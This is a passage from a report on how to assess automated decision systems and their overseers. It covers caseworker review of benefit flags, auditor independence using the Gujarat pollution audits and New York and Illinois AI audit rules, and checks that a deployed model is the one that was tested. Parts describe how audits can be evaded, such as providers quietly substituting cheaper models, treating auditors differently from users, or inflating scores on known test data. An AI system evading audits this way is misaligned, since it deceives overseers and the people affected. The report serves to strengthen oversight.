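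Participants who reported more trust in the system used the evidence less (r = −.29) and the explanations more (r = .26). The first correlation is weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation between people. It is also unclear what caused it, because the researchers measured trust after the task. Distrust may have led people to check, as one participant wrote: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Others may have lost trust after finding that a document contradicted the verdict. In either case, high trust is not evidence that users have been checking, and the tribunal would learn more by measuring how often caseworkers open the documents in a file.

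The paper also reports that participants who trusted the system followed its advice more often, but this finding deserves little weight because the overall result and the results for the three groups point in opposite directions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints the paper, so the two count as one study. The participants were not professional fact-checkers. The documents were also short, and caseworkers with a 40-page file might check less.

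### Whether people and AI do better together

An agency may concede that its system and its staff both make mistakes and argue that each will catch the other's. This does happen in some tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, including these two:

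| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People improved the AI's results when identifying birds but worsened them when judging hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 found the same pattern. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that studies with different scales can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance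 (g = −0.54). Explanations made no significant difference.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because most of the AI systems were simpler than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. But the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since obtained a similar result for generative AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone (g = −0.35).

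The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between studies. The human checks of the agents' work were small. This time, explanations and dividing the work between people and AI were both associated with larger gains over people working alone, but the analysis cannot show that either caused the gains.

The agency can't tell from the averages whether its own screening is more like the hotel review task or the bird task. To find out, it would have to score the system alone, caseworkers alone, and caseworkers with the system on the same claims. If it has only compared caseworkers with and without the system, it may have shown that the system helps them, but it hasn't shown that they correct the system's mistakes.

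### What a human signature is supposed to add

Many rules treat a person's approval as a safeguard whether or not anyone has made this comparison. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. A nominal reviewer can satisfy the first kind. The other two assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green finds that most research contradicts this. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to verify it, and when they override it, they often make the result worse.

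Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct its predictions. Green argues that judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He also argues that requiring human approval creates a false sense of security and shifts blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he and the vendors had chosen the technology.

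None of the policies calling for meaningful oversight defined it. EDPS has since proposed a definition, though not as a legal interpretation. It considers oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is not merely a formality, and effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, particularly by preventing or reducing harm. Drawing on earlier research, EDPS says effective oversight requires the reviewer to have a means to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

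Employers can undermine human review. In Poland, staff who advised jobseekers could formally override an algorithm that sorted people into categories of support, but they had heavy caseloads, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that claimed back supposed benefit overpayments, performance targets were based on the number of debt notices, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Reviewers may also fail to correct bias. EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's.

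Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out when human involvement is meaningful enough to take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, have the power to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. A reviewer could meet all these conditions and still miss most of the system's errors. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its output and 67% say they do significant checking, but these figures don't measure how many errors the checks caught.

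### Testing the reviewers

Research done elsewhere cannot supply that number for a particular office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and that researchers have only begun to study real workplaces. But an assessor can measure a review step directly by planting cases with known answers.

Suppose the agency wants its flags to stop payments and promises that a caseworker will review each flag first. At five minutes each, reviewing 6,500 flags takes about 540 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job. To find out what the reviews achieve, the assessor takes 300 of last year's flagged claims that have since had a full review, 200 of them sound and 100 overpaid. The assessor uses claims the system actually flagged because sound claims picked arbitrarily and given a flag would look less suspicious than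 the system's real mistakes.

The assessor changes the names on the claims and mixes them into the ordinary queue over several months, so that the queue as a whole still has about three sound claims for every overpaid one. Caseworkers know that the queue contains test claims but not which ones they are, and the assessor removes each test claim before anyone writes to a claimant. At five minutes a claim, the test takes 25 hours of staff time.

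If caseworkers clear 60 of the 200 sound claims, they catch 30% of the wrong flags, with a margin of error of about six points. If they also clear 10 of the 100 overpaid claims, they wrongly reject 10% of the correct flags. The table applies these rates to a year's flags and compares the results with clearing one flag in four at random.

| | Caseworkers | Random clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claims cleared | 1,470 | 1,225 |
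| Overpaid claims cleared | 160 | 400 |
| Total flags overturned | 1,630 | 1,625 |
| Precision of the remaining flags | 29.6% | 24.6% |

The two overturn about the same number of flags, so in either case the agency could report that its staff "overturn a quarter of all flags". The planted claims show the difference, and also that the caseworkers' improvement is too small. If wrongly stopping a payment does as much harm as correctly stopping one does good, precision has to exceed 50% for the stops to do more good than harm. Caseworkers who still cleared 10% of the overpaid claims would have to clear at least 71% of the sound ones to reach that level.

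A very low overturn rate can still be informative if the assessor knows how often the system is wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to EDPS. This could mean that officers were deferring or that the recommendations were usually right. At the agency, where 4,900 flags a year are wrong, 95% agreement would show that review was failing. Staff would be overturning 325 flags a year and, even if every overturn were correct, would catch fewer than 7% of the wrong ones.

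Time records help in a similar way. If comparing the claim form with the payslips takes at least three minutes, a caseworker who closes a case in 40 seconds hasn't compared them. At 40 seconds a case, the whole year's review would take 72 hours instead of 540. A long time is weaker evidence of care, since the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else.

The assessor should report results for each reviewer as well as the average. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research showing that people vary widely in their ability to tell faces apart, so how well review protects against a false match depends on the reviewer. At the agency, an average catch rate of 30% could come from one caseworker who catches 50% of the errors and another who catches 10%, and claimants cannot choose who reviews their case.

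The assessor can also give some of the planted claims to other caseworkers without the flag. If these caseworkers judge the sound claims correctly much more often, the flag is swaying the reviewers. The agency could then have reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. Green considered this promising, but it did not help in the heart-sound study. In the final stage of that study, physicians who decided first scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. An agency that adopts this remedy should therefore test it too.

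The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests giving deliberately misleading information to reviewers who disagree with the AI. This could show whether they hold to a correct judgement under pressure. The toolkit also says organisations should give reviewers manageable caseloads and log every override with its reasons.

The results of these tests don't apply to claims that reviewers never see, and Yorke notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs they do see. The agency's caseworkers see only flagged claims. Only about one in 234 unflagged claims contains an overpayment, so reading those too would be slow work, and the caseworkers' attention would probably drift.

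Green would require an agency to produce such evidence before it adopts an algorithm, and to submit its justification for public review and approval. He argues that if officials distrust a system so much that they expect staff to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

### What expert users notice

But Green's survey also reports that staff who used an algorithm to screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Experienced users often know things that are not in the system's data. For example, a caseworker may learn by phone that an employer has changed its pay date, which makes two months' wages appear in one month and look like undeclared income. The developer's tests would not reveal this problem if their data came from before the change.

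Overrides are useful evidence even when reviewers miss most errors. In the planted-claims example, caseworkers catch only 30% of wrong flags, but 1,470 of their 1,630 overrides (90%) are correct, compared with 75% if they overrode flags at random. An override is a fairly good sign that a particular flag was wrong. A caseworker's approval is much weaker evidence about whether a flag was right.

The developer can then use the logged reasons to find faults that affect many claims. If 120 overrides mention the same employer's pay date, the developer can correct the dates, rerun all claims from that employer's staff and count how many flags disappear. Other caseworkers will have approved some of those flags.

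Complaints from users and claimants can provide similar leads. A single verified complaint proves that a fault exists, but complaints cannot give an error rate, because many people with good reason to complain never do. An agency that records only the number of complaints loses details that its developer could use to identify which claims to rerun.

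## Who should do the assessment and who pays

Someone has to plant the test claims, score the decisions and report the result. If the hypothetical agency does this itself, the managers who bought the system will want a good score, and if the developer does it, so will its sales staff. A university researcher has less at stake but may never get access to the claim files. A court or buyer reading an assessment therefore needs to know who wrote it and on what terms.

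### What each assessor can see and may overlook

An organisation's own staff usually know the most about its systems. Epic's developers found that first-hour sepsis scores were erratic, and HMRC's internal auditors established that nobody had formally assessed the risks of suspending Child Benefit. But internal staff depend on the organisation for pay and promotion, and their managers can shelve a report. Staff may also share a mistaken assumption without being dishonest, such as Epic's assumption that sepsis cases could be counted from hospital bills.

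A hired auditor can see confidential material under contract and may have examined similar systems elsewhere, but the client decides whether to hire that auditor again. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI.

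Regulators can often demand documents, and they don't need the organisation's repeat business. But they may have few specialists and thousands of organisations to watch. A regulator that approved a system also has a reason not to look for faults in it later. If a ministry uses the system, the regulator's budget may come from the same government. Britain's National Audit Office avoids this problem because it reports to Parliament.

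Researchers, campaigners and journalists who assess a system uninvited choose their own questions and publish without permission. They often have to work from public information, which is why ProPublica could fit a formula to COMPAS scores but couldn't establish whether COMPAS used race. They can also overlook evidence that a system works as advertised, since a journalist gains little from reporting it.

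A finding deserves more weight when it goes against the assessor's interest. If the agency's own staff report that the system misses half of all overpayments, a tribunal has little reason to suspect them of exaggerating. If a campaign group that opposes the system gets full access and finds no serious fault, that is better evidence for the system than the same finding from the developer.

### The terms that make an assessor independent

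Independence depends on a handful of contract terms more than on the assessor's character:

- Who selects the assessor? A developer with several to choose from can pick the most lenient.
- Who pays, and can the fee change with the result?
- Who sets the scope, and can the assessor widen it after finding something unexpected?
- Who may publish the report, and can anyone delay or edit it?
- Who may dismiss the assessor, and for what reasons?

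These terms matter even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose developers renew a lenient assessor's contract 90% of the time and a strict one's 40% of the time. After five renewals, about 59 out of 100 lenient assessors would still have their client, compared with about one out of 100 strict assessors. The market would end up with mostly lenient opinions even if every assessor reported its sincere view.

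An assessor's past work for a developer can also create a conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and is then hired to evaluate them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

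### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that the terms on which auditors are hired and paid change what they report comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution over three visits and sent the report to the plant and the state regulator.

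The audit rules included many safeguards. The regulator certified auditors every two years and could decertify them for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

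Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement for two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
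3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The following figures, added up from the researchers' estimates, are the shares of pollution readings within the legal limit.

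| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, the readings for soot and dust were especially suspicious. Auditors reported 73% of them as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of readings were above the limit, while back-checks found that 59% were.

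Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors choosing to join the reform. A firm could use the same staff and equipment at both groups of plants, so the difference most likely came from the terms it worked under.

The plants responded as well. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at ordinary ones, mainly because the dirtiest had cut back. A few extreme readings at ordinary plants account for part of this difference, though the researchers have reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

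The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant under the reform got the whole package. The pollution auditors reported jumped just when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to work best together. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay an auditor it had not chosen.

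### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI has much the same conflict of interest, since the company being assessed commonly chooses and pays the assessor, but the reform also relied on conditions that AI audits may lack.

An assessment is easier to check if it measures a quantity that a second person can measure again. The benefits system is easier to check than a chimney, because a chimney's emissions change between visits, while the agency can run stored claims through the same version of the software twice. A second team can also review a sample of the claims to see whether the assessor's reference answers were right. An auditor's judgement that a company's "safety controls are adequate" is much harder to repeat, since two competent, honest people might disagree about it.

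Random assignment also needs enough assessors. Between 34 and 42 audit firms worked at the plants in each year of the experiment. If only three firms could examine an advanced language model, choosing among them at random would do less to keep the assessor independent of the developer, especially if two of them already advised it.

Truthful reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on pollution. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once. The regulator also approved the changes and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. An honest AI audit might change very little if it goes to a regulator with no power to penalise anyone.

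An outside party with many reports can look for results that cluster just inside a limit, and this requires no new institution. If 40 benefits systems had a 5% limit on false positives and 30 of them had audited rates between 4.5% and 5%, someone should repeat a few of the tests.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such software only if it has been audited within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to mandate an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

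The audits are narrow. For tools that select or reject people, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose applicants at random would tend to score close to 1 for every group.

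In a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published neither is ignoring the law or has no tool that it covers.

The city had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department struggled to identify violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's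 summary, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that other failings included inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of the bias audits, and that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Complaints probably could not have been enough, because rejected applicants seldom know that software screened them and so don't know they have a reason to complain.

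### What American law requires in December 2026

Illinois has gone furthest in regulating the companies that build the most advanced models. The governor signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 each must hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether it has complied.

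California and New York have similar laws on frontier developers, but neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In Illinois, an auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have expertise in the safety of frontier models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must hand over unredacted versions of documents it has published in part, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

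However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. Gujarat's old system also had certified auditors and penalties for false reports, yet its auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because a large audit firm has a reputation to protect and Gujarat's auditors often sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. But even when fees can't depend on the result, an auditor may still worry that an unfavorable report will lose them next year's contract.

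The law also concerns a different kind of harm from wrongly stopped benefits. The version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly website defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore pass its Illinois audit while its model wrongly flagged 4,900 claimants a year.

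At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company is to have: internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

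The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies acknowledged that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In early December they agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

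The arrangements differ most in who chooses the auditor and who learns the result.

| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution and control measures | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed | Researchers, at random | A central fund, at a flat rate | The same, with back-checks | The plant and the regulator |
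| New York City | The employer or the tool's vendor | The employer or vendor | Selection rates by sex and race | The public, in summary |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Compliance with the developer's safety duties | The public, under the law's publication rules |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Whether the company's controls work | The board committee |

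The accord's signatories say its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but as reported, the auditor gives its findings to the board committee and the company doesn't have to publish them. A hospital buying a signatory's model might learn that an auditor exists but not what it found.

### Four levels of assurance

Two independent audits can justify very different amounts of confidence. One auditor may read documents that the company selected, while another examines its systems and questions its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference.

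At lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation, including models that only its own staff use. At level 4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters to the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. They think the developers of the most advanced models should aim to reach level 2 soon, where the auditor sees more confidential information and depends less on what the company says. Levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible in January 2026.

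So even the best audits available when the proposal appeared could not exclude serious deception by the company. For ordinary systems too, a tribunal could usefully ask the agency's assessor what would have to be true for the report to be badly wrong. For example, the developer might have supplied last year's software instead of the version in use. An assessor can rule this out by taking a copy from the agency's own computers. If the assessor hasn't done that, the report should say so.

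Many of the contributors who proposed the levels work for organisations that assess, certify or insure AI systems, so they have some interest in the outcome. This is a reason to have other people decide how many audits the law should require, but it doesn't justify rejecting the scale, which makes weak audits easier to recognise.

### Objections to relying on auditors

Desai objects that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the promise with a brief review by a firm that helped design its controls. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. Defenders can reply that the accord gets auditors into the companies within months, whereas the first Illinois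 audits aren't due until 2028, and that the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Their case will be much stronger if those standards specify who may select and dismiss an auditor.

Cost is a more serious problem for small organisations. If a proper yearly assessment of the invented system costs £100,000, the agency pays £1 for each of its 100,000 claims. A local council that used the same software for 2,000 claims would pay £50 for each. Councils could share the cost of testing the software, but each would still need to pay for a test on its own cases, because the same model can do well in one place and badly in another. Desai suggests matching the demands to the risk, so a system that prompts phone calls would need less scrutiny than one that stops payments. Paying less than the measurements cost, as the plants in Gujarat did, doesn't work.

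Qualified assessors are also scarce. Desai notes that technical specialists understand how models behave and can be attacked, while professional auditors know how to examine an organisation's controls and evidence, and neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could work together on one audit, and propose accrediting auditors by level and speciality. Requiring independence makes the shortage worse, because the people who best understand a developer's models have often worked there, and a waiting period for former employees keeps them out.

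The benefits agency would have less trouble finding assessors. To test a score based on 20 facts, it mainly needs a statistician and some experienced caseworkers from another office. The shortage of assessors is worst for general-purpose language models, but even there, anyone who can measure error rates on benefit claims can test the decisions without knowing how the model works.

The most troubling objection is that audits may reassure people without making anything safer. An employer that publishes a bias audit might let applicants think someone had also checked whether its tool chooses good staff. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company can tell customers that it has hired an auditor, whatever the auditor later finds.

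Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become box-ticking. They want every report to state its scope, its level of assurance and the conditions under which it stays valid, and its conclusions to be treated as withdrawn once those conditions no longer hold. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that the United States created for company accounts in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals. That body can inspect auditors and penalise them for bad work, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors, who therefore have the same reason to please them. Congress didn't require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of such auditors.

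### What a buyer can arrange without a new law

Public buyers can write better terms into their contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into government purchasing, and the Gujarat reform could serve as a model for those requirements. The buying agency shouldn't choose the assessor, because its managers also want the purchase to look wise. It could ask a public audit office to pick one at random from a list of qualified firms. The developer would pay the audit office a fixed fee before the work began, and only the audit office could dismiss the assessor, for reasons stated in the contract.

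The assessor would define the tests, and the contract would fix a date for publishing the report. Before publication, the developer and the agency would have two weeks to point out factual errors, but they could not change the conclusions. The published version could leave out claimants' details and the developer's trade secrets, though a tribunal that needed the full report could still see it.

The contract should also pay for back-checks. Suppose the assessor tests caseworkers with the 300 planted claims described earlier, and a second team then re-examines a random 60 of them. If the assessor had falsified 15 results, the chance that the sample included none of them would be about 3%. If the assessor had falsified three, the chance would be about 51%, but three false results among the 200 sound claims would change the reported catch rate by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5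 for 15 false results.

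## What the assessor needs to see

The contract must also specify what the assessor may examine. The invented agency could offer a web page that takes a claim and returns a score (black-box access), a copy of the software (white-box access), or a desk in the office with access to files and staff (outside-the-box access). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which uses these terms, notes that audit proposals often leave the choice open. It argues that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

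### Queries, internals and records

An assessor who can only submit claims and read the results can measure how often the system is wrong if they have claims with known answers. They can also change one fact about the woman with two part-time jobs and see whether the flag disappears. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because queries produce concrete evidence about the system being audited.

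Queries are a poor way to rule out rare faults. Suppose a leftover rule in the agency's software flags every claim with an old form code that appears on one claim in 5,000. An assessor who runs 1,000 ordinary claims has an 82% chance of never seeing the code. Even if the code turns up once, the wrong flag will look like any other error. Someone who could read the software might find the rule in a morning.

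The agency's points score is a formula, so an assessor can read it to see whether nationality adds any points. Nobody can read the billions of numbers inside a large language model this way, but assessors can still test what information they contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the model's internal activity whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. If it can, the information is present, but the model may not be using it. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are still imperfect.

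The assessor needs the records behind the training data to check whether the overpayments in it were real, because neither the formula nor the model's internals can show this. The records might reveal that the agency had labelled everyone who didn't answer a letter as overpaid. The system would then have learned partly to predict who doesn't answer letters, and a test that used the same labels would count those predictions as correct. Complaints and interviews with staff can reveal other problems, such as a manager who discourages caseworkers from clearing flags. Someone also has to run the current software to find out how it would treat a new claim, since paperwork can't show that.

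| What the agency claims | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| The system wrongly flags at most 5% of sound claims | Queries, and claims with independently checked answers |
| Nationality adds no points to the score | The formula |
| The language model ignores nationality | Queries that change only nationality, and preferably the internals |
| The developer trained the system on confirmed overpayments | Training data and the reviews behind it |
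| A caseworker checks every flag before payment stops | Decision logs with times, and interviews with caseworkers |

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about the first claim in the table, since nobody can read an error rate off source code. But an assessor can settle the claim about points for nationality in minutes by reading the formula, whereas thousands of queries could only suggest an answer.

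The assessor may also need access from more than one company. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that a deployer's system may rely on another developer's model. If the agency's supplier built its screener on a rented language model, a contract with the supplier alone may give the assessor access to the supplier's own software but not to that model.

### Matching the tested system to the one in use

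An error rate is evidence only about the system that produced it, and a company selling access to a language model might not run the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained variant, or a different model altogether. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a company that uses a cheaper substitute for only a small share of requests. This is hard to detect from the answers, because honest companies also choose different settings and add unpublished instructions.

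Mismatches can happen without dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model Kimi K2, as run by some companies, matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how it used software tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

A company may also treat an assessor differently from its ordinary users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The paper proposes making the company answer a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The company would then have to falsify many more answers to fake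 a good result, which would make it easier to catch.

A version number helps only if the software behind it stays the same. A hash, a short code computed from a file, is safer because changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The agency could record a hash of its formula and its threshold of 60, and the assessor could confirm that the tested copy had the same hash. A language model needs a longer record, covering the model itself, its full instructions, its randomness setting, and any software that prepares the files or filters the answers. Small differences in any of these can matter, as Yorke's comparison of eight setups showed.

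### Re-running logged cases

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the agency may have run some claims through other software. The assessor can draw 300 claims at random from the year's log, run them through the tested software and compare the results with the log. If other software had processed 1% of all claims and given each a different score, this check would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The log should include the scores, because if it held only flags, and the other software had changed the flag on a quarter of those claims, the chance would drop to 53%.

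Language models are harder to check by rerunning the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and how many requests they are handling at once. These differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

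Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token *i*, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ. The software then adds a random number *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the randomness setting *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ.

The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the seed can regenerate them. The assessor feeds the logged text into a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, subtracts the logged token's total from the highest total. The difference is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token. When the company had run the model as stated, more than 98% of tokens matched, so frequent or large differences suggest that the company used a different model or settings.

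This method distinguished the full model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly using 300 tokens of output (area under the curve above 0.999). It was less reliable at detecting a small change in the randomness setting when the company and the assessor used different chips. The assessor also needs the seed and a trusted copy of the model, which a supplier may refuse to share if the model is secret.

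### Proofs that a stated model gave a stated result

A developer can keep its model secret and still prove which model it ran. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) extends the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier to whole evaluations. The developer publishes a hash of the secret model, runs the model on a set of test cases, and attaches a proof to each result. Anyone can then confirm that the model with that hash produced the results, and calculate its score. A claimant who later disputes a decision can challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced it. The proof can be made after the decision, so it need not slow down ordinary work.

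If the cryptography is sound, such a proof shows that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. It does not show whether the woman's hours were entered correctly, whether the test's reference answers were right, or what the caseworker did with the flag. A proven test score also does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model could be certified as over 99% accurate on test data its developer already knew, yet be under 30% accurate on fresh cases.

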